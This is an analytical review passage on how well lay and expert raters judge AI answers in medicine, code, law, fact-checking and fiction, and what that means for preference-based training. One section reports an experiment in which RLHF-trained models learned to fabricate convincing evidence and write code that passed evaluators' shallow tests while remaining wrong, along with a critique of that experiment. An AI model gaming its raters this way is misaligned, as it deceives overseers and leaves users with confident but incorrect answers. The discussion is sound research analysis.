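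Afolabi and colleagues conclude that physicians distinguished between the models while laypeople found them all comparably good. This fairly describes laypeople's trust ratings, which differed by only 0.15 points between the top and bottom models, compared with 0.54 for physicians' accuracy ratings. It does not fit laypeople's ratings of actionability (whether an answer gives clear steps to take), which put the models in the same order as the physicians' ratings and spanned 0.71 points. On ease of understanding, laypeople reversed the physicians' order.

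Afolabi and colleagues did not ask for an overall choice, and they did not ask the laypeople about accuracy. If the laypeople had chosen the better answer overall, they could have favored either the model the physicians thought most accurate or the one the physicians thought least accurate, depending on how they weighed clear steps against easy reading.

Lay trust was only weakly correlated with accuracy among ChatGPT's answers (0.03) and Claude's (0.12), but more strongly among Gemini's (0.47). It had no statistically significant correlation with potential harm for any of the three models. Laypeople also found ChatGPT's more accurate answers somewhat harder to understand (a correlation of −0.37), which would make f smaller.

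These correlations are weak evidence, since each rests on 30 answers and is one of 45 that the researchers calculated. The ratings were also noisy. Even after averaging, each group's scores had a reliability of only about 0.5, where 1 would mean no noise. Two groups with identical underlying opinions would therefore show a correlation of only about 0.5, so the figure for Gemini is about as high as it could be. The laypeople averaged about 25 years old, and most of the physicians were still in training. Physicians are also an imperfect standard, since clinicians sometimes prefer unsafe answers.

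The material rated in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* seems to have contained few blatant mistakes for anyone to notice, and physicians flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) comes closer to testing whether lay raters notice errors, because it separates AI answers of high and low accuracy. Lay participants rated the high-accuracy answers above doctors' answers on most measures, so they may have had some sense of accuracy, but they still rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors'.

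A study of advice about technology-facilitated abuse, such as a partner spying through someone's phone, found a similar result. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), experts marked answers as perfect or imperfect, and participants rated how confident they felt about following the answers and how difficult that would be. Participants' ratings did not differ significantly between perfect and imperfect answers, but participants agreed poorly with each other, which could have hidden a modest difference. Their ratings did differ between the four models, so they were responding to something in the answers.

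### Code, law and science

In programming, a computer can often check whether an answer works, so experts need not be the standard. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), programmers recruited through Prolific tried to repair faulty Python code using either the standard error messages or versions rewritten by a language model. They found the rewritten messages more readable and less mentally demanding, especially the short, practical ones. But the rewritten messages did not reliably help them fix more bugs, work faster or need fewer attempts.

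This result shows that people can prefer an explanation that brings them no measurable benefit. It doesn't test whether they notice errors, because the rewritten messages were not wrong. A developer who collected preferences between the two kinds of message would still reward the rewriting, and might be right to, since a more pleasant message that works equally well is an improvement. Rewarding what raters prefer becomes dangerous when they take the feeling of clarity as a sign that the content is correct.

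*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) tested programmers repairing code with or without help from GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model, and used a mathematical proof tool to check each repair. Expert programmers often recognised and ignored the model's invented answers, while novices were at serious risk of being misled, though complete novices benefited when the bugs were simple. The sample was small, but the pattern is what the formula predicts if experience mainly raises d.

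In law, *Objection Overruled!* (2024) found that laypeople who did not know the source were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers. One possible reason is that lawyers often hedge by setting out both sides and warning against certainty. If the law is uncertain, a lay preference for the confident answer would push f below one half. But the experiment did not control the length or complexity of the advice. Being more willing to act on the model's advice is also a mistake only if that advice is worse, and lawyers might have preferred it too.

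The references in a scientific answer are easy to count, but checking whether they exist and support the text takes work. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators tended to treat dense answers with many references as good, whether or not the references were credible or relevant, and they missed factual errors.

Raters who know the subject may still not check an answer for errors. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts tested a system that answers questions about research papers, and only one set out to check whether its citations were correct. Others came across wrong citations by accident. So d depends on what raters do as well as what they know. Neither study of scientific answers had lay and expert raters judge the same answers, so the two studies cannot show which group would catch more errors.

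### Training a model against judges who miss errors

So far d and f have been held constant, but training changes the answers that raters see. If a model earns more reward for convincing errors, its later answers may contain more of them, making errors harder to notice and more attractive when missed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on this effect.

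Researchers trained one model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and another to write short programs. Both tasks had known correct answers. People then judged whether the outputs were right, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The 35 people who judged answers were experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and the ten who judged programs were students with Python experience.

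None of the models was trained on the evaluators' own judgments. One question-answering model learned from a reward model fitted to judgments that people had made earlier, without a time limit, about similar arguments. Another learned from a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. The programming model earned a reward when a program it wrote passed the two simplest tests for that program, a rule that imitated how the evaluators checked code.

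Training made people approve of the outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the outputs became barely more correct. The evaluators' mistakes increased:

| Source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | All judgments mistaken, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
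| Two simplest program tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Laziness does not explain the change, because evaluators used their full three minutes on the passages before and after the models were trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The question-answering models had learned to invent more convincing evidence and argue consistently for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests the evaluators thought of but failed others.

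In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the software cut them to fewer than 500 during training, which made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer from the text, by GPT-4o's assessment. The reward models were not given the passages. Because the model being trained could seldom find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, there was little to reward except persuasive writing.

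Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They used a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passages. The language model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had stayed around 50%.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but one of their own results does not fit. When they removed the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the right answers, but something else must have contributed to that pattern. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two versions of the experiment. In the programming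 version, the software cut off about a third of the problems, though they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect there.

Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They argue that cutting long texts is common in practice, and that hiding the passage imitates people who have no time to check a long source. But a hurried reader can still look up a doubtful quotation, whereas this reward model could never check the passage. The experiment is best read as a test of what happens when d is close to zero. Under those conditions, the language model learned to persuade without becoming more accurate.

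The corrected experiment is more encouraging about lay judgments. A reward model trained on the votes of ordinary website visitors made another model more accurate once the reward model was given the evidence, so the visitors' lack of expertise was not the obstacle. But the passage contained everything needed to settle the question, whereas a question about warfarin does not come with all the information needed to answer it.

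### What time, tools and averaging can fix

Lay raters could catch some of the errors they miss in a hurried judgment. Groups of three to five people, reading without a time limit, produced the correct answers to the questions about long passages. A lay rater can look up warfarin with a search engine, and even modest help could be enough. With f at 0.4, raising d from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the share of raters who choose the warning from 46% to 58%, which reverses the direction of training.

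However, tools help only if they reveal the error. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study could run the programs, but their simple tests missed the faults. Someone who does not suspect a drug interaction may never search for one. A language model could point out possible problems for the rater to check. In the study of emotional support, the LLM judges agreed fairly well with the experts about endorsing, so they might flag it for lay raters, though Chi and colleagues did not try this.

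Another approach is to ask more people. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had 1,128 Americans rate the accuracy of news articles from only the headline and opening lines. Facebook's software had selected the 207 articles for fact-checking. Each person rated 20 of them and spent about 36 seconds on each. Three professional fact-checkers researched the same 207 articles, spending up to half an hour on each of the first ones.

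The fact-checkers' accuracy scores had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other. When laypeople could see who had published an article, the average score of eight of them, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. With 22 laypeople, this correlation reached 0.66, significantly higher than the correlation between fact-checkers. Ratings from ten laypeople cost about 90 cents per article.

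The comparison slightly favors the crowd because Allen and colleagues measured the crowd against the average of three fact-checkers, which is less noisy than the single fact-checkers they compared with each other. Adjusting for this lowers the crowd's 0.66 to about 0.57, a little below the fact-checkers' 0.62. That is still impressive for people who had read only a headline and a few lines, especially since individual participants often misjudged the articles.

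Laypeople with more political knowledge, or a stronger habit of thinking analytically, agreed more with the fact-checkers. But a crowd of 26 of only such people did not significantly outperform a mixed crowd of the same size. Selecting raters mainly saved money, because about half as many of the selected raters were enough to match how much the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

The reason lies in the kind of error that averaging removes. Suppose each rater's score is the true value plus a bias b that all raters share, plus a personal error with variance σ² that is independent of everyone else's. For the average of n raters:

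expected squared error = b² + σ² / n

If the shared bias b is 0.5 and the standard deviation σ of raters' personal errors is 1, the expected squared error of the average score is 1.25 for one rater, 0.35 for ten and 0.251 for a thousand. Adding more raters brings it closer to 0.25 but never below. Averaging cancels the personal errors because some people score too high and others too low, but it doesn't remove the shared bias, which shifts every score in the same direction.

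In the fact-checking study, political biases could partly cancel because the crowds contained equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, who tend to err in opposite directions. Lay raters' errors don't cancel when nearly all of the raters like confident answers or none of them has heard of a drug interaction. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, recruiting more people from the same pool then makes a wrong choice more likely. When each rater independently has a 40% chance of choosing the warning about warfarin, a majority chooses it 25% of the time with 11 raters but only 2% with 101. If better tools raise each rater's chance to 58%, a majority of 101 chooses it about 95% of the time.

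Developers often can't tell whether adding lay raters would catch more errors. In the study of emotional support, a majority of about three lay raters caught 60% of the confirmed instances of endorsing. If each rater had the same 57% chance of spotting each instance, a majority of 15 would catch about 70%. If some instances were obvious to everyone and the rest invisible to nearly everyone, extra raters would catch almost no more. A developer could find out by collecting many lay judgments on a few answers that experts have already checked.

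Fact-checking is also easier in one respect, because nobody had optimized the headlines to score well with the crowd. A language model, by contrast, is trained to give answers that score well under a reward model fitted to raters' judgments. The reward model averages over raters even if only one person judges each pair, because it is fitted to all the comparisons together. With enough data, the effect of scattered lapses of attention can average out, but the reward model cannot distinguish raters' shared failure to notice an error from a real preference.

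## Differences of taste between trained and general readers

When two people prefer different short stories, usually neither has missed a fact that would prove them wrong. Writing is therefore useful for studying differences in what raters want rather than what they know. It is also especially hard to say whether training makes someone a better judge of writing or just a different one.

### Imitations of fifty authors

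Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. These writers and three now-dated language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. Writers and models received the same instructions, which contained 20 excerpts by the author being imitated, a description of that author's style and a summary of what the passage should cover.

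The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 of the authors, training it further on that author's complete works.

Readers then compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. To judge quality, they chose the better-written passage. To judge style, they also read the author's original and chose the closer imitation. Three of the 28 writers judged each pair, along with about 20 general readers, drawn from 516 college graduates on Prolific. Of the 10,920 judgments, 1,440 came from the trained readers. The table gives the percentage of judgments in favour of the AI passage, with the odds ratio in brackets:

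| AI passage and question | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, style | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) |
| Prompted, quality | 27% (0.13) | 57% (1.82) |
| Fine-tuned, style | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Chakrabarty and colleagues divided the odds that readers chose the AI passage by the odds that they chose the human one, so a ratio of 1 means no preference. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, then:

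odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

The ratio of 8.16 is the square of how often trained readers chose the fine-tuned passage relative to the human one. They chose it 2.86 times as often, or 74% of the time (2.86 / 3.86). Without taking the square root, the result would be 89%. The squaring also makes the other preferences look stronger than they were. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe 0.16 and 0.13 as six- to eight-fold preferences for human writing, but trained readers chose the human passages only about two and a half times as often as the prompted AI ones.

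The percentages for prompted text are averages over three models, so GPT-4o alone gives the fairest measure of the effect of fine-tuning. When judging quality, trained readers chose its prompted passages 19% of the time and general readers 62%, a gap of 43 points. After fine-tuning the gap was 12 points, almost entirely because the trained readers' choices had changed. The comparison is still imperfect because the fine-tuned passages covered only 30 of the authors, and GPT-4o had corrected their grammar and awkward phrasing before anyone read them.

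### Different tastes or careless readers?

General readers barely agreed. On prompted text, their Fleiss' kappa was 0.10 for style and 0.08 for quality, compared with 0.58 and 0.41 for trained readers. A kappa of 0.08 means that two general readers picked the same passage about 55% of the time. On text from fine-tuned models, general readers' agreement rose only to 0.26 for style and 0.12 for quality. Trained readers' agreement rose to 0.67 for quality but fell to 0.54 for style.

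Carelessness could explain why the general readers differed from the trained readers on style, but not why they differed on quality. Random choices pull any preference towards 50%, and the general readers were at 51% for style. For quality, careless readers with the trained readers' taste should have chosen the prompted AI text between 27% and 50% of the time, if they were equally careless about every pair. The general readers chose it 57% of the time, and the confidence interval for their odds ratio (1.53 to 2.15) excludes an even split. They also preferred the fine-tuned text more strongly than the trained readers did, whereas carelessness would have weakened that preference.

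Low agreement between individuals can hide a taste that the group shares. If kappa is roughly the share of variation in single judgments that comes from the passages, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over n readers:

reliability = n × kappa / [1 + (n − 1) × kappa]

For the quality of prompted text, reliability was 0.62 for the panel of 19 general readers who judged each pair and 0.68 for the panel of three trained readers. A developer could therefore replace three trained readers with 19 general ones and get data that are nearly as reliable but favour different passages.

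The groups differed in more than their training in writing. The trained readers had written all the human passages. None judged their own, but they had all done the same exercise and may have liked solutions that resembled theirs. They also earned at least $75 for ten comparisons, while the general readers earned about $15 an hour.

The wording of the question may also have mattered. Readers were told to consider coherence, effectiveness and fluency, with fluency defined as "natural and smooth writing". General readers who took this literally had a reason to favor smooth AI prose that a trained reader might find lifeless.

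### Poets and students rating the same poems

An older experiment, done without AI, gives clearer evidence that lay readers can have standards of their own. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008), ten published poets and 106 students rated 205 very short science-fiction poems by other students. They scored each poem's creativity from 1 to 6, using their own sense of what is creative. The correlation between the two groups' average scores was only 0.22.

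Individual students were less consistent than individual poets. A panel of ten students would have a reliability of 0.58, against 0.80 for ten poets. But the real panel had over a hundred students, and the reliability of their average was 0.94, higher than the poets' 0.83. Dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities estimates what it would be without noise:

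0.216 / √(0.832 × 0.935) = 0.24

So noise explains almost none of the gap. As a group, the students consistently liked different poems from the ones the poets liked.

The students' scores must contain an error, because the highest average for a poem was 6.88 on a scale that stops at 6. This casts doubt on the finding that students scored more generously (4.47 on average, against 3.09), and it may have affected the correlation. Experts and novices agreed more closely in a similar comparison using student short stories, where their ratings had a correlation of 0.71.

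Popular taste in fiction is also regular enough for a reward model to learn. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum, treating the story with more votes as the better one. The best models agreed with the votes on 78% of new pairs. The researchers had removed pairs with close votes, which made the task easier, and balanced the pairs so that favouring longer stories would not help.

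The researchers read 50 of the pairs and found that the winning stories often had a twist or a good joke, while many losing stories felt dry. Grammatical errors did not generally distinguish the losing stories. This is some evidence against Chakrabarty and colleagues' suggestion that general readers may focus on surface features such as grammar, clarity and flow.

However, people who vote on stories for fun are probably keener readers than most crowdworkers. Fein and colleagues used one of their reward models to pick the best and worst of many AI-written stories, then showed both to crowdworkers, who preferred the story the model rated best only 56% of the time. "General readers" may therefore include several groups with different tastes.

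### Recognising AI text

The trained readers may have disliked the prompted passages because they sounded like AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues investigated this with Pangram, which estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages, 3% of the fine-tuned ones (one in 30) and none of the human ones. In the prompted condition, the odds that a trained reader would choose a passage were 6.3 times lower for style and about 7.5 times lower for quality if its Pangram score was 1 rather than 0. General readers did not penalise text that Pangram could detect as AI-written.

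This result adds less than it seems to, because Pangram scored nearly all the human passages close to 0 and nearly all the prompted AI passages close to 1. Its score therefore showed little more than whether a human or an AI wrote the passage. Dividing the odds by 6.3 is the same as multiplying them by 0.16, the odds ratio in the table above.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the association between Pangram's score and trained readers' choices clichés explained. Claude listed possible clichés in each passage, and the researchers kept those that two of them independently accepted. The share of words in clichés accounted for 16.4% of the association before fine-tuning and 1.3% afterwards, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning reversed the trained readers' preference by removing quirks such as clichés.

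The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Even before fine-tuning, the three features in the analysis together accounted for only about a quarter of the association. After fine-tuning, there was almost no detectable text left to analyse. Fine-tuning also changed the vocabulary, the tone and the closeness of the imitation at the same time, and any of these changes could have won over the trained readers. A direct test would replace only the clichés in a prompted passage and ask trained readers to judge it again.

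The readers' written reasons suggest that clichés and stock imagery played some part in their preferences. All three trained readers who judged a pair of Junot Díaz imitations preferred the human version to Gemini's. One complained of "overwrought metaphors", including tears described as "a torrent that mirrored the storm inside you". In another three judgments, which compared the same human passage with the fine-tuned GPT-4o's, readers preferred GPT-4o's version and praised its slang and energy.

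Readers can also mark a text down simply because they believe a machine wrote it. Porter and Machery (2024) showed people without expertise in poetry poems by famous poets and ChatGPT's imitations. According to eWeek, these readers rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty, but judged a poem more harshly if the researchers said AI had written it.

In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, a critique of Porter and Machery's experiments, Davis (2024) recounts that readers did slightly worse than chance at guessing whether a poem was written by a human or an AI. Porter and Machery, quoted by PsyPost, attribute this to the AI poems being simpler and easier to understand, and to readers mistaking the complexity of the human poems for machine incoherence. Because all the readers were non-experts, the experiments can't show whether poets would have preferred the human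 poems.

Some people are much better than others at spotting AI text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people to label 300 non-fiction articles, half of them written by AI. Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles in the first batch, but also flagged about half of the human ones. A fifth person, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect, so the researchers recruited four others who often used language models for writing. On the first batch, these five caught 93% of the AI articles on average and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

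The frequent users had received no training or feedback from the researchers. They looked for words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", as well as formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings. The other four took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. But experience with one model does not always carry over to the next. One of the frequent users caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer model at the time, and none of those the researchers had disguised to seem more human.

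Russell and colleagues asked readers who wrote the articles, not which ones they liked, so they didn't test whether frequent users come to dislike the phrases they recognise. That dislike could also partly explain the trained readers' verdict on prompted AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured recognisability with software and didn't ask readers to guess the source, so their results can't separate distaste for bad prose from distaste for AI.

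### Better judgment or professional convention?

Training may help readers notice qualities that others miss. Someone who has read hundreds of drafts will notice a stock metaphor at once, and may see that a passage explains a feeling the reader could have inferred. The trained readers agreed with each other and tended to point to the same phrases, which fits this account. They also chose fine-tuned AI text over their own colleagues' work, so they were not simply favouring human writing. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which experts from different cultures agreed when judging art, which would be surprising if each had only learned local rules.

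But training may also teach the conventions of a profession, and all 28 trained readers came from American programmes. Creative-writing courses are known for telling students to show rather than tell, and one trained reader rejected Gemini's Díaz imitation in those terms. People who have learned the same rule will agree even if following it doesn't make a story better for anyone else.

Kaufman and colleagues define what counts as creative in a field by the judgment of its experts. They also allow that ordinary viewers may be better judges of what moviegoers will enjoy, so the choice between trained and general taste depends partly on what a model is for.

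The two accounts are compatible. Readers can tire of a phrase they enjoyed at first, so a rule against clichés could be a convention that reflects how tastes change as people read more. The evidence on people with partial training fits either account. Kaufman and colleagues report that gifted high-school writers' ratings correlated significantly with experts' ratings, and that theatre enthusiasts fell between novices and experts in how reliably they rated. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, suggest using such "quasi-experts" as a compromise when full experts are hard to find.

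One way to tell whether general readers miss flaws or have different tastes would be to show them the trained readers' reasons and ask them to choose again. If they abandon a passage once they notice its clichés, they had missed something they cared about. If they see the clichés and still like the passage, the disagreement is one of taste.

Readers might also change their minds out of deference, so the experiment should hide who wrote the reasons. It should also show trained readers the general readers' reasons, to see which group is easier to persuade. Both groups in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study had to explain every choice in two or three sentences, so these reasons already exist.

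In another test, general readers would spend several weeks reading a lot of fiction, without lessons or feedback, while a comparison group read something else. If the fiction readers' preferences moved towards those of trained readers, exposure alone would be enough to explain the difference, without the rules taught in writing programmes.

Teaching people to match expert scores would be less informative about taste. Dollinger and Shafran (2005), in *Note on Consensual Assessment Technique in Creativity Research*, studied a way to calibrate nonexpert judges to experts' judgments from earlier studies. This method may be useful for producing ratings, but a student can learn to predict which poems a poet will admire without coming to enjoy them.

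If general readers' preferences change after exposure to one model's writing, they may have learned to judge prose better or merely tired of that model's habits. Giving them passages by an unfamiliar model with different habits would help distinguish these explanations. If their judgment has improved, their choices should still move closer to those of trained readers, whereas boredom with the first model's phrases should matter much less.

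## Where expert preferences are also unreliable

Developers can hire subject experts to avoid lay raters' mistakes, but this helps only if the experts use their knowledge when choosing between answers and other experts would choose similarly. The paired experts in MultiPref disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons, but the dataset's creators selected them by education, so practising professionals are a fairer test.

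### Clinicians' votes and their own safety scores

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) examined judgments from MOOVE, an online platform where clinicians evaluate language models' answers to medical questions. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons between answers from 13 models, without knowing which model wrote each one. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on separate criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A negative score meant a clinically significant fault.

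The researchers could therefore check whether clinicians voted for the answer they themselves had scored as safer. They had complete data for 5,168 comparisons. On any single criterion, between 39.0% and 46.0% of votes went to an answer that scored no higher than the rejected one. These figures combine ties with contradictions, which the table separates:

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Equal scores | Chosen answer scored lower |
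|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

Ties make up most of the headline figures. Clinicians rarely voted for an answer they considered more dangerous. When they scored one answer as more harmless, they voted for it 93% of the time (54.0 out of 58.0), and the equivalent figure for accuracy is 97%. A tie isn't necessarily a failure, because if two answers about ibuprofen both warn of bleeding, the clinician has to choose on other grounds. In 19.8% of votes, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the available criteria.

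The close match between votes and scores may be partly artificial. A clinician who likes an answer may score it generously on everything, and having to score harmlessness reminds clinicians to look for harm. An experiment could measure this by randomly assigning clinicians to vote with or without scoring the answers first.

Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the votes from different features of the answers. They measured success with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 for predictions no better than guessing and 1 for perfect ones. Accuracy and harmlessness scores reached 0.551. Length, together with the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness, reached 0.588. For a choice between two answers, these figures translate into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the predictions gave to the answer the clinician really chose:

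typical probability = 0.5^(1 − R²)

This gives 0.73 for the safety features and 0.75 for what Elhassan and colleagues call surface features, a small difference. The surface group also has three features, while the safety group has two. One of the three, completeness, is hardly superficial in medicine, where an answer that omits the bleeding risk is both incomplete and dangerous. Surface features still led within individual specialties, where their share of the explained variation ranged from 54% in internal medicine to 66% in urology.

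All the features together reached only 0.731, far less than the sum of the two groups' scores, so the groups largely overlap. If clear, thorough answers are usually also the safe ones, a reward model can predict most votes by rewarding clarity and thoroughness alone. A language model trained against it might learn to sound thorough without becoming safer. The researchers did not train a reward model, so this risk is plausible but unmeasured on these data.

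### Why the model rankings don't settle the matter

The comparison of whole models seems to be stronger evidence against the clinicians' preferences. Their favourite, GPT-OSS 120B, received failing scores for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper plots preference against these failure rates and reports a rank correlation of −0.64.

The minus sign means that preferred models failed more often if the researchers used preference ranks, with 1 for the most preferred model, but less often if they used preference scores. The published table supports neither reading. It lists 12 of the 13 models, and the correlation between their preference ranks and failure rates is only about 0.06. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.5 in either direction could easily arise by chance.

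A correlation near zero between preference scores and failure rates would not show that clinicians ignore safety. It could arise even if every clinician always chose the safer answer, because a model's preference score depends on its opponents and its failure rate depends on how hard its questions are. The models faced different cases. Only those that accept images had to answer questions about electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), where 89.9% of answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness. If two of these models misread the same recording and the clinician votes for the less harmful answer, the winner rises in the preference ranking even though its answer still counts as a failure.

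The finding on length has a similar weakness. Clinicians tended to prefer the longer of two answers, and about half of the long answers failed on harmlessness, compared with 23% of the short ones. But difficult cases may produce both longer answers and more failures. To show that length misleads clinicians, the researchers would need to compare long and short answers to the same question.

### Reversing votes that contradict the scores

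Elhassan and colleagues propose a correction that reverses a clinician's vote for answer A if the clinician scored answer B higher on harmlessness or accuracy. They then recalculate the ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, and several models change places.

This rule assumes that the scores are right whenever they conflict with the vote, and that any shortfall on either criterion outweighs everything else. But a clinician might reasonably prefer an answer that is much more accurate and only slightly less harmless. If A scores higher on accuracy and B on harmlessness, the rule reverses the vote whichever answer the clinician picks. The scores are also uncertain, since clinicians agreed with each other less about accuracy than about most broader qualities.

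At the rates in the table, the rule would reverse at most about 6% of votes. It doesn't change votes between answers with equal scores, so it can't correct those where the rater chose an answer for its polish.

### What experts check when nobody asks

Many expert votes come without scores. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) describes a version of Chatbot Arena open only to clinicians. In it, 357 clinicians cast 1,571 votes on answers to their own medical questions and gave reasons for 153 of those votes. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and only about a fifth concerned accuracy. This doesn't show that clinicians value detail more than accuracy, because they would naturally mention detail when both answers seemed accurate.

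Half of the clinicians' votes took less than 55 seconds, although a typical pair of answers ran to about 8,000 characters, or roughly five minutes of reading. Many clinicians presumably skimmed, but they seem to have responded to more than appearance. They favoured bold text, yet when Wu and colleagues adjusted for length, formatting and citations, the models' ratings barely changed (a correlation of 0.96 with the unadjusted ones). As with MultiPref, though, a ranking can be stable even when individual votes are wrong.

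Even domain experts may assess citations lazily, so *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) suggests giving them explicit criteria or a tool that displays the relevant passage. The wording of the task can also affect whether an expert notices an error. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), raters who face an answer with both strengths and weaknesses construct a judgment from whichever quality happens to stand out. A pharmacist asked whether an answer covers drug interactions would immediately spot a missing warning about warfarin, but if asked only which answer is better, might pick the clearer one without considering drug interactions.

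A 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease found an extreme version of this gap. Pathologists recorded features of patients' biopsies and then rated how serious each case was overall. These overall ratings barely correlated with how long the patients survived. A statistical formula that combined the recorded features did predict survival, so the pathologists had seen the relevant signs but had not combined them well.

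### Asking experts for criteria

This suggests collecting experts' knowledge through a rubric, a written list of criteria that raters or LLM judges score separately for each answer. *PRBench* argues that self-contained criteria make evaluation more objective and less sensitive to style. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that rubrics can also improve training. Three physicians rejudged each of 7,034 medical comparisons from existing datasets. GPT-5.1 then drafted criteria to explain the majority's choice, and other physicians corrected the drafts until two of them agreed. A small model trained on the results improved from 5.2% to 22.9% on the hard version of HealthBench, a test of medical conversations.

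HealthBench also uses rubrics, so it favours a model trained with them. The criteria start from physicians' overall choices, and if most of the physicians overlooked the same danger, the draft criteria may omit it too. The physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of the comparisons and split two to one on the rest, so on average two physicians agreed about 70% of the time. The physicians matched the original users' choices 60% to 64% of the time.

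A shared rubric does not guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI answers about mental health on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. Intraclass correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, so most of the variation in single scores came from the raters rather than the answers. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about answers on ADHD. But the typical deviation was only about half a point on a five-point scale, and reliability inevitably looks poor when the answers are of similar quality.

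Some of the disagreement was a matter of principle. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers 2 out of 5 for clarity about the limits of AI, explaining that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another thought suggesting professional help was enough. A narrower criterion, such as "states that it is an AI", would probably make their scores agree, but it would not settle whether a good answer needs that statement.

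The psychiatrists also seem to have let a general impression influence separate scores. Their ratings of a potential harm's severity and its likelihood had a correlation of 0.91, although these are different questions. The MOOVE clinicians may have done the same.

Narrower criteria can work better. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), raters agreed substantially when they judged answers to people with symptoms of psychosis against criteria developed with psychologists and psychiatrists. But these raters were not domain experts, so they may have agreed because they had fewer professional convictions that conflicted with the criteria.

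When clinicians write their own rubrics, they still disagree, but about the criteria. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how different clinicians' rubrics ranked the same AI-written medical notes. The median Kendall's tau, a measure of how similar two rankings are, ranged from 0.38 to 0.57 across experiments. Ignoring ties, those values mean that two clinicians' rubrics put 69% to 79% of pairs of notes in the same order.

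### When stated criteria don't match the scores

Experts may also be unable to describe their own standards. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, who had scored business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity and innovativeness. The researchers tried to get Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now dated model, to predict each expert's exact scores.

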